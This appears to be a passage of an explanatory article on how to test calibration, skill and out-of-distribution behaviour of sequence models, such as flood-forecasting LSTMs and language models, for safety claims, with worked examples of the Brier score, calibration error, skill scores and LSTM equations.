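# Testing the calibration and out-of-distribution generalisation of sequence models for safety claims

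## What has to be shown when someone claims a sequence model is safe in new conditions?

A sequence model is a computer model that reads or produces ordered data, such as words or daily river levels, one step after another. Hydrologists use sequence models to forecast floods, and the large language models behind chatbots are sequence models too. Developers train a model by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of past examples from particular places, years and sources. People then use the model somewhere else and at a later time. Anyone who calls it safe in those new conditions is making a claim about events that nobody has recorded yet, and how far the old results support that claim depends partly on the model's design.

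### How sequence models handle the past

A recurrent network carries the past forward in a state, a list of numbers of fixed size. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current input, and then an output from the new state:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Training sets the parameters of the functions f and g. A flood model of this kind might take in each day's rainfall and temperature and predict the next day's river flow. Snow that falls in January and melts in April can affect the April forecast only if the state still holds some information about it.

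A state space model follows the same scheme with a simpler update. It multiplies the old state by one matrix, adds the input multiplied by another, and uses a third to turn the new state into an output. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, classify such models as recurrent because the output depends on earlier inputs only through the state.

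The transformer, the design behind most large language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every past token. The newest token yields a third list, a query. An operation called attention compares the query with all the stored keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call this store eidetic memory. It keeps every token exactly and grows with each one. They call the state of a state space model a fading memory, which stays the same size however many tokens the model reads and loses detail along the way.

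Many recent language models combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, with state space layers, which are recurrent. Memory use roughly halved, and reasoning scores stayed within about 1% of those of the original transformer after the same additional training. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 model releases up to September 2026 and reports that such hybrids are spreading, though the strongest open models still keep a store of individual tokens. Evidence about how recurrent states fail is therefore relevant to some current language models as well as to flood models, though in the language models it applies only to the recurrent layers.

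### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Shifts are usually classified by which probabilities involving the inputs, x, and the outcome the model should predict, y, have changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the three standard cases this way.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), stays the same. An example is a storm season wetter than any in the training record. The laws of runoff are the same, but the model has no training data from conditions that wet.

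In a label shift, some outcomes become more or less common but each keeps its usual signs, so p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a language model sorts messages to a clinic, and flu rises from 10% of the messages to 30%, but patients with flu describe it as they did before. If the model was right when it gave messages a 50% chance of flu before the rise, then by Bayes' rule about 79% of the messages it gives that figure are now from patients with flu, so its probabilities are wrong even though the model has not changed.

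Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now goes with a different outcome. For example, a new dam upstream can change how much flooding follows a given amount of rain. This shift is hard to detect because the rain looks the same as before, so comparing new inputs with old ones does not reveal it.

Engineers can prepare for a shift they foresee. If they trained a self-driving car in San Francisco and plan to run it in Boston, they know to expect snow. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, say the difficulty lies in shifts that nobody anticipated. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, which change the inputs without hurting performance. They studied tabular models, which work on spreadsheet-like data rather than sequences. A detector that reacts to any change in the inputs raises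 false alarms for benign shifts, while a model can fail under a harmful shift without any outward sign.

The phrase "out of distribution" is incomplete unless we specify in what respect. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, take the example of a traffic-sign reader (an image model) for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which its makers claim it works. A rare European sign lies inside that domain but hardly appears in the training images. The rare sign is the bigger problem for safety because the makers' claim covers it despite the lack of training data.

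### Shifts peculiar to sequences

Sequences may also be longer than those in training, and keeping performance on them is called length generalisation. Recurrent models often fail at this, although they look well suited to it because their update can be repeated indefinitely. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token, at each position in a text. In models trained on sequences that were too short, perplexity rose sharply past the training length.

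Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's "unexplored states hypothesis" is that long sequences push the model into states that training never produced. This shift is invisible in the inputs, because the text at position 8,000 is much like the text at position 800. In a small version of Mamba-2, a well-known state space model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, where the training sequences had ended. To test the hypothesis, they trained Mamba-2 models a little further, starting each sequence from the final state of a different one. About 0.02% of the original training budget was enough for the models to hold their performance out to 32,000 tokens, although none of the extra training sequences was longer than before. Starting from random noise did not fix the larger models, so the states apparently have to be realistic.

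Every model's training data ends on some date, and all real use comes after it. Changes over that time can produce any of the standard shifts. For example, a warmer climate may bring heavier rain, and new housing on a flood plain changes how fast the rain runs off. For a language model, the right answer to the same question, such as who is prime minister, changes over time.

New conditions also include inputs that the model's own earlier outputs have altered. A language model writes by adding each new token to its own input, but in training it mostly continues text that people wrote. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and for years they disagreed over how much it mattered. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that errors do accumulate under the standard training method. Later experiments are easier to interpret because they edit the history directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing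 Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum, looking up one number per turn in a dictionary supplied in the prompt. They then replaced the models' past answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of mistakes rose, beyond the loss due to length alone. The effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

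Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, got a starker result from one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. The model had to number the records in a ledger. After step 100 of each run, Serval changed one of the model's answers to make the count ten too high. The error was still there 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. In a second set of 20 runs, a reminder of the correct count came before each message, and every run returned to the correct count within two steps.

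Using a model can also change the outside world, and with it the data the model then receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys such cases, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to satisfy a credit model. The survey writes D(θ) for the distribution that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Test data from before the launch come from a different distribution. Flood warnings can lead to what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls self-negating feedback, where people act on a prediction and so prevent the outcome. If engineers lower a reservoir after a warning and the river stays within its banks, the records show a false alarm, and the next version of the model may well learn from those records.

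### What a full safety claim contains

With so many ways for conditions to change, "the model is safe" says very little. A safety claim worth testing names a system, the conditions of use, a harm and a limit on how often the harm may occur, and it comes with a degree of confidence. For an invented flood-warning model it might read:

> Version 3 of the model gives twelve hours' warning of at least 99 in 100 floods that reach houses. This claim covers the rivers of the upper valley with their present dams and land use, the model's present gauges and weather feed, and storms of up to 150 mm of rain a day. The evidence supports the claim with 95% confidence.

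*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications run on language models that another company maintains and can update without notice, so the version number matters. The conditions matter even more, and a small change in them can be enough to cause failure. In Serval's ledger, Qwen3-8B made no counting error in 8,000 steps without added text, but lost count in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each step. The first result would have justified certifying the counter only for the conditions in which it was tested. A safety case, the structured argument behind a safety claim, therefore has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

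The limit needs a unit, because one missed flood in 100 floods is very different from one missed flood in 100 days. Developers sometimes avoid giving a number by claiming that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which reviews 112 studies, finds that these claims frequently leave out both the failure budget and how well the older system was assured. Without that information, the claim is hard to check and may not be reassuring.

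Confidence is separate from the limit, but people easily confuse the two because both are probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong in one of every 20 such predictions. The resulting 95% describes the reliability of the forecasts rather than the weather. In the flood claim, "1 in 100" similarly refers to floods, while "95%" refers to the evidence. The same tests can justify more confidence in a claim of limited risk than in a claim of no risk, so a developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim.

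### Accuracy, calibration and failure rate

A forecaster can do well on any of the usual measures without having a low failure rate. Suppose a forecaster states the chance of a flood every day for ten years, making 3,650 forecasts, and issues a warning whenever that chance is above 50%. Floods occur on ten of those days.

One model puts the chance of flooding at 0.27% every day. It is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, because floods came on 0.27% of days. It never triggers a warning, so it is right on 99.7% of days but misses all ten floods.

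A second model gives a 90% chance of a flood on 30 days and zero on the rest, and all ten floods fall within those 30 days. It is right on 99.5% of days, slightly fewer than the useless first model. Its calibration is poor, because a flood followed only a third of its 90% forecasts. It missed no floods, but residents might stop heeding its warnings after 20 false alarms. Catching all ten floods is also limited evidence that it rarely misses one, because a model that misses one flood in ten on average would still catch ten in a row about 35% of the time.

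New conditions can worsen one of these qualities without affecting the others. Calibration is averaged over many forecasts, so a model can be well calibrated across all days but poorly calibrated on the few days of extreme rain that the safety claim is about. Rudner and Toner stress that good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ meaningfully from the training data.

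### Two words with two meanings

Weather forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration, while engineers use it to mean how seldom a system fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works with the probability of failure on a random demand from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations that a system meets in service. The model that said 0.27% every day has excellent reliability in the forecaster's sense but none in the engineer's sense when used as a flood alarm. Because the engineering measure is defined over the operational profile, it also depends on that profile staying the same. Safety-critical software typically has to handle a preset number of random demands without a failure, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes. If the profile changes, that record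 comes from a mix of situations that the system no longer meets.

"Verification" also means different things in different fields. Forecasters use it to mean comparing forecasts with what happened. Many computer scientists use it to mean a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input in a defined set. Safety engineers use it for both testing and proof. Hodge and colleagues, for example, include in model verification both trials at a model's performance limits and formal checks where possible.

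Proof and comparison with outcomes support different parts of a safety claim. A proof might establish that the flood model always issues a warning when the upstream gauge reads above four metres, whatever the other inputs, even on days unlike any in the record. It could not establish that the gauge reads correctly, or that the town floods only when the river passes four metres, because those are facts about the valley. Comparing forecasts with outcomes does test the model against the valley, but only on recorded days. Some methods rely on an assumption to cover other days. Conformal prediction, for example, attaches a range to each forecast and guarantees mathematically that a chosen share of outcomes, say 95%, will fall inside, provided that the new data come from the same process as the earlier data. Rudner and Toner observe that this condition fails in the applications where models are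 prone to go wrong and people most want the guarantee.

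## How are calibration, skill and reliability measured?

The first of the two invented flood models was well calibrated but missed every flood, so testers need measures that separate calibration from usefulness. Weather forecasters have developed most of these measures since 1950, and people who test language models now use many of them.

### Scores that reward honesty

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop weather forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Under the scoring systems of the day, a forecaster could often do better by predicting something other than what he thought would happen. Brier's remedy was to have forecasters state probabilities and to score them by squared error. For an event that either happens or does not, the modern form of his score over N forecasts is

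BS = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

where pₜ is the stated probability and yₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier himself added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is q but states p. Her expected score is

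q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's stated probability does not affect q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only if she states her true belief. A score is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If we score by the absolute error, |p − y|, the expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below a half this is smallest at p = 0, so someone who believes the chance of flooding is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives other examples of such improper scores. Developers who train or choose computer models by an improper score will likewise end up with models whose probabilities are wrong.

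The log score is also strictly proper. It is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident mistakes more heavily. If a flood follows a forecast of 1%, the Brier score for that day is 0.980 and the log score is 6.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier score hardly changes, at 0.9998, but the log score doubles to 13.3. That sensitivity is useful when a safety claim concerns rare events, but one flood after a forecast of exactly zero makes the average log score infinite. Language models learn by minimising the log score of the next token, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log score.

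River flow is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, and a forecast of it can be a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to this case. For every possible threshold, it takes the forecast probability that the flow will stay at or below that threshold, computes the squared error, and adds up the results:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

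Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the observed value, and 1{z ≥ x} is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from an ensemble, a set of forecasts from several models or several runs of one model. This form is the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. If two members forecast river flows of 100 and 140 cubic metres per second and the observed flow is 150, the CRPS is 30 − 10 = 20. A single forecast of 120 would score 30, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error.

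### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score on its own does not show why a forecast did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts that do. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that the forecaster said P_k on n_k occasions, and let f_k be the share of those occasions on which the event happened. Within a group, the average squared error is the squared gap between forecast and frequency plus the variance of the outcomes:

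(P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

The overall variance of the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall frequency or base rate, equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. Rearranged, that gives

Σ (n_k/N) f_k(1 − f_k) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)²

Averaging the first expression over the groups and substituting the second gives Murphy's result:

BS = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

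The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a smaller value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different frequencies, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 10% in 900 cases and 60% in another 100, and the event happens at exactly those rates. Conditions then change, and the event happens in 30% of the cases to which the model still assigns 10%.

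| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency where the model says 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Frequency where the model says 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Base rate | 15% | 33% |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.036 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1275 | 0.2211 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.249 |
| Skill over the current base rate | 0.18 | −0.13 |

The Brier score rose by 0.144. About two-thirds of that (0.094) came from uncertainty, because events with a base rate of 33% are harder for any forecaster to predict than events with a base rate of 15%. Miscalibration added 0.036. The remaining 0.014 came from a loss of resolution, which occurred because the cases the model separates had become more alike, even though its forecasts had not changed.

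The skill figures in the last row compare the model with a forecast that always gives the base rate. That forecast's reliability term and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A model therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out. After the shift, the model's resolution is 0.0081, well below its reliability term of 0.036. If the developers changed the 10% forecasts to 30%, the Brier score would fall to 0.213 and skill would rise to 0.04. Recalibration cannot restore the original skill of 0.18 because it does not recover the lost resolution.

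High resolution is not enough either, because the resolution term is the same whether high probabilities go with frequent events or with rare ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time. It has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability, and reversing its answers would give a perfect forecast.

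The split also explains why, of the two invented flood models in the previous section, the one that caught all ten floods has the worse Brier score. It forecast a 90% chance of flooding on 30 days and scores 0.0045, while the model that forecast 0.27% every day scores 0.0027. Nearly all of the deficit comes from miscalibration. With 33% in place of 90%, the first model would score 0.0018 and have a skill of 0.33 over the base rate, but it would stop issuing warnings unless somebody lowered the warning threshold from 50%. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event can make sense when a miss has serious consequences, and that squared-error scores penalise this harshly. So a claim about missed floods needs a count of missed floods as well as a Brier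 score.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's three-term split from the Brier score to strictly proper scores in general, including the log score. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gave a simple way to calculate these terms by scoring the original forecasts, a recalibrated version of them, and a reference forecast such as the base rate. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the score, resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the reference, and uncertainty is the score of the reference.

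### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Most models output many different probabilities, so testers group similar ones into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A reliability diagram plots the average predicted probability in each bin against the share of cases in which the event happened. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. Points below it mean the predicted probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. In the worked example, the shift moves the point at a predicted probability of 10% from the diagonal up to an observed frequency of 30%. A flat line means the forecasts have no resolution.

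Brier printed the same information as a table for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He added that good agreement between stated and observed probabilities would not show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecasters gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Forecasters call this tendency sharpness, and many reliability diagrams show it by including a count of the forecasts in each bin.

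The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean stated probability p̄_b and the observed frequency ȳ_b in each bin b, weighted by the bin's share of the N cases. In the worked example, it rises from 0 to 0.18. For language models, the stated probability is usually the model's confidence in its own answer, and the event is that the answer is right.

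The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 95% confidence and 85% of them are right, while the other half have 85% confidence and 95% of them are right. Confidence and accuracy both average 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is 10 points too high for half the answers and 10 points too low for the rest. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind with the usual 15 bins.

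Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but leave fewer cases in each bin, and chance then creates gaps that look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of every answer, the average gap due to chance is under one percentage point with 1,000 answers in a bin, but seven points with ten. The best number of bins therefore grows with the sample, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of bins, the bound on the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes eight times as many. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes dropping the bins and training a classifier to judge whether each stated probability is too high or too low.

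A model can also have an ECE of zero and be useless, as when it predicts the base rate for every case and so has zero resolution. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn of a similar problem in language models. If a model's confidence is nearly the same on every question and happens to be close to its average accuracy, its ECE will be low even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. For this reason, they print a reliability diagram beside every ECE.

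ECE and the Brier score can rank models in opposite orders. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141) but a worse Brier score (0.183 against 0.149). Opus was less well calibrated on average, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The benchmark used ten bins, averaging 20 questions each. In a bin of that size, a perfectly calibrated model at 90% confidence would show a gap of about five percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance, so part of even the lowest ECE, 0.067, may be noise.

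### Skill depends on the reference

A skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

S is the model's average score, S_ref is the reference's average score, and S_perfect is the score of a perfect forecast. A perfect Brier score is zero, so for Brier scores the formula becomes 1 − BS/BS_ref. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. Skill scores matter most for rare events, because a model can get an excellent Brier score by always predicting that the event won't happen.

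Whether a model's skill is positive or negative can depend on the reference forecast. After the shift in the worked example, the model's skill is −0.13 against a constant forecast of the new base rate, 33%. But nobody knew that rate when the shift began. A constant forecast of the old rate, 15%, would have scored 0.2535, and the model's skill against that forecast is +0.02. People were therefore right to use the model rather than the old average, but they should have stopped once they knew the new rate.

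Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature and found a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. The long-run distribution of temperatures scored about 0.22, so the forecasts appear to have a skill of about 0.36. But Europe was warming, and a simple rule based on the previous year's temperature scored 0.18. The forecasts' skill relative to that rule is only about 0.23. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever people would use if the forecasts were not available, which is often a stronger baseline than the long-run average.

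Hydrologists usually report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is a skill score for single-valued forecasts based on squared error:

NSE = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

Here yₜ is the observed flow, ŷₜ is the forecast, and ȳ is the average flow over the test period, used as the reference. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) report a median NSE of 0.75 across 269 river catchments in western Canada for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network. They describe this figure as comparable to established benchmarks.

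Whether such a figure is impressive depends on the river. For example, a river might average 300 cubic metres per second in the wet half of the year and 100 in the dry half, with daily flows varying around each average by a standard deviation of 40. Forecasting the seasonal average every day would give an NSE of 0.86, so a model with an NSE of 0.80 on that river is less accurate than a forecast that uses only the date.

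Pooling data from different places can inflate skill in the same way. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one valley and on 50% in another. A forecast that always gives each valley its own average has a Brier score of 0.17. The average over both valleys is 30%, and a forecast of 30% everywhere scores 0.21. Measured against the 30% forecast, the valley averages have a skill of 0.19, even though they contain no information about the day's weather. The Joint Working Group suggests splitting the data by season, region or intensity, as long as each part has enough cases for trustworthy results.

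The reference needs even more care for language models, because each model forecasts whether its own answers are correct. The baseline in *Confidence Bench* is a model that guesses among four options and assigns 25% confidence each time, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse, at 0.191, but the guesser's answers are easier to forecast because most of them are wrong. Opus 4.1 was right on 67% of questions, so a constant forecast of 67% would have scored about 0.220. Against that reference, its confidence has a skill of 0.13. The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103. Measured against their own accuracies of 76% and 83%, their skills are about 0.44 and 0.28, so Opus 4.6 was considerably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

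All of these figures share a technical problem, because skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. If the reference comes from the test outcomes themselves, a forecaster can improve her score slightly by reporting probabilities that differ from what she believes, although for the Brier skill score this gain vanishes as the number of forecasts grows. Testers can avoid the problem by calculating the reference from earlier data.

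### Checking forecasts of quantities

Testers can check the calibration of forecast distributions by looking at where in each distribution the outcome fell. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the outcome equals the median forecast, the PIT value is 0.5. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, the PIT values should form a flat histogram between 0 and 1. A U shape usually means that the distributions were too narrow, because too many outcomes fell in the tails. A hump means that they were too wide, and a slope indicates bias. For ensembles, testers can make the same check with a rank histogram, which is built by counting how many members lie below each observation.

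A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compared four forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes, and all four had essentially flat histograms. Each outcome was drawn from a bell curve centred on a random number representing the current state of the weather. The ideal forecaster gave that curve as its forecast. The climatological forecaster ignored the current state and always gave the long-run distribution. The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the correct curve with a second one, shifted up or down at random. The Hamill forecaster, named after a meteorologist, picked at random from three flawed forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

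| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval, also fails to distinguish these forecasters, but interval width and CRPS do. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions they can produce while staying calibrated.

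Coverage at one level does not guarantee coverage at another. In the same paper, a standard statistical model forecast wind speeds at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Good overall coverage also does not guarantee good coverage on extreme days. If a flood model's 90% intervals contain 92% of outcomes on ordinary days and none on the wettest 2% of days, its overall coverage is still just over 90%.

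### The size and the order of uncertainty

Many flood models predict a single number rather than a distribution. To gauge their uncertainty, developers often train several copies from different random starting points and measure how much the copies' predictions differ, which is called the ensemble spread. This spread may be much smaller than the actual errors, or it may not be largest where the errors are largest.

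Gallant and Wilson measure size with the ratio

SD(y − μ̂) / (s √((M + 1)/M))

The numerator is the standard deviation of the errors of the ensemble mean μ̂ over a group of days. M is the number of copies, and s is the typical spread, which is the square root of the average variance between copies over those days. The factor involving M accounts for the uncertainty in the mean of a few copies. If the true flow behaved like one more copy, the variance of the error would be s² for the truth plus s²/M for the mean, and the ratio would be exactly 1. For their ten copies, the correction is about 5%.

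A ratio of 2 means that errors are twice as large as the spread implies. Part of the excess may be noise in the river gauges, which disagreement between copies would not capture. Another part may be errors that all copies share, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty rainfall data. Shared errors cancel when we compare one copy with another, so they do not add to the spread. Gallant and Wilson found ratios of about 2 at low flows and higher ratios as flow rose. The next part of the evidence, on unfamiliar conditions, covers this pattern.

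A sparsification curve tests whether the forecasts with the largest spread also have the largest errors. The tester removes the forecasts with the largest spread, a few at a time, and recalculates the average error of the rest. If the removed forecasts are the least accurate, the average error falls quickly. The tester then repeats the process, removing the forecasts with the largest actual errors first, to get an "oracle" curve, which shows the best possible result. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and it is zero when the ordering is perfect.

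The curve would be identical if every spread were ten times smaller, because only the order of removal counts. A model can therefore have an excellent AUSE even if its uncertainty estimates are far too small. Gallant and Wilson's ensemble had a good AUSE, 0.071, but its errors were well above its spread. Spread even tended slightly to understate errors most in the catchments where it ranked them best. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a popular measure for yes-or-no forecasts, has the same limitation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten doesn't change it.

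Ranking forecasts by uncertainty needs a reference for comparison, just as skill does. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of days with the largest ensemble spread, the error of the remaining forecasts fell to 29% of its original value, against 14% for the oracle. Removing the 10% of days with the highest predicted flow, without using the spread, reduced the error to 35%. Most of the reduction from using the spread therefore reflects larger flows having larger errors, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the spread identifies where the ensemble is weak.

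### Scoring sequences

Testers can score a language model by token, by position or by whole answer. Scoring by token is the simplest, because the model already gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log scores of the tokens add up to the log score of the text. Small errors in the token probabilities therefore compound over a long text. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability of 37%, compared with 13% if each token has a probability of 98%.

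An average over tokens gives long texts more weight. If nine answers have ten tokens each and a tenth has 910, that one answer supplies 91% of the average. Averaging over tokens also mixes easy and hard parts of a sequence, so it is useful to score by position, averaging over many texts at the 100th token, at the 1,000th and so on. A plot of these scores clearly shows the rise in perplexity beyond the training length, described in the previous section, which a single average over each text would dilute. Similarly, a tester can score a flood model's forecasts for one day ahead separately from those for five days ahead.

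The product of token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. A model can be certain that the answer is 12 and still give a low probability to each sentence that says so, because the probability is split between wordings such as "the answer is 12" and "it comes to 12". Müller and colleagues compare several methods that address this. On multiple-choice questions, they use the probability of the token for the chosen label, such as B. For longer answers, one method sorts the likely alternatives to each token by whether they would contradict the original meaning, then multiplies the resulting token confidences. Another ignores token probabilities, has the model answer the question ten times, and takes the share of responses that reach the same final answer. If seven of the ten arrive at 12, the confidence is 70%. These methods can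 give very different figures for the same model, so anyone who claims that a language model is "calibrated" has to specify the unit, such as the token, the exact wording or the final answer.

Sequences also contain less evidence than their length suggests, because neighbouring steps are not independent. If a flood model underestimates a river's level on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, because water from the same storm is still draining into the river. If the correlation between errors is 0.9 for consecutive days and shrinks by the same factor with each further day, ten years of daily forecasts estimate the average error only as precisely as about 190 independent forecasts would. Even ideal forecasts can have correlated errors if they are made more than one step ahead. A storm that forms unexpectedly on Thursday causes errors in both Monday's forecast for Saturday and Tuesday's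 forecast for Sunday. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can depend on each other up to k − 1 steps apart.

The usual remedy is to treat a larger unit as the sample. Gallant and Wilson's test data cover 877,729 days of flow, summed across 269 catchments. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole catchments at random rather than single days, so their sample size is effectively 269. Even that may be too high, since one storm can flood several neighbouring catchments.

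Language-model benchmarks have the same structure. Müller and colleagues collected 10,000 responses per model on each multiple-choice dataset, but these came from 250 questions, with four answer options each and ten responses per option. If the responses were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the responses to each question were all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

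## Why do recurrent models fail beyond the range they were trained on?

A test score measures a model's performance only in conditions like those in the test data. A recurrent model can face conditions outside that range when an input is larger than any in training, as in a record storm, or when a sequence is longer. Large inputs are easier to analyse than long sequences. Most machine-learning flood models are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), and an LSTM's equations limit how high a flow it can predict.

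### Inside an LSTM

An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from one day to the next, the cell state c and the hidden state h. Each list has one entry per unit, and a flood model may have 64 or 256 units. From the day's weather, xₜ, the network calculates the following:

| Part | Formula | Range of each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | 0 to 1 |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | 0 to 1 |
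| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | −1 to 1 |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | no fixed limit |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | 0 to 1 |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | −1 to 1 |

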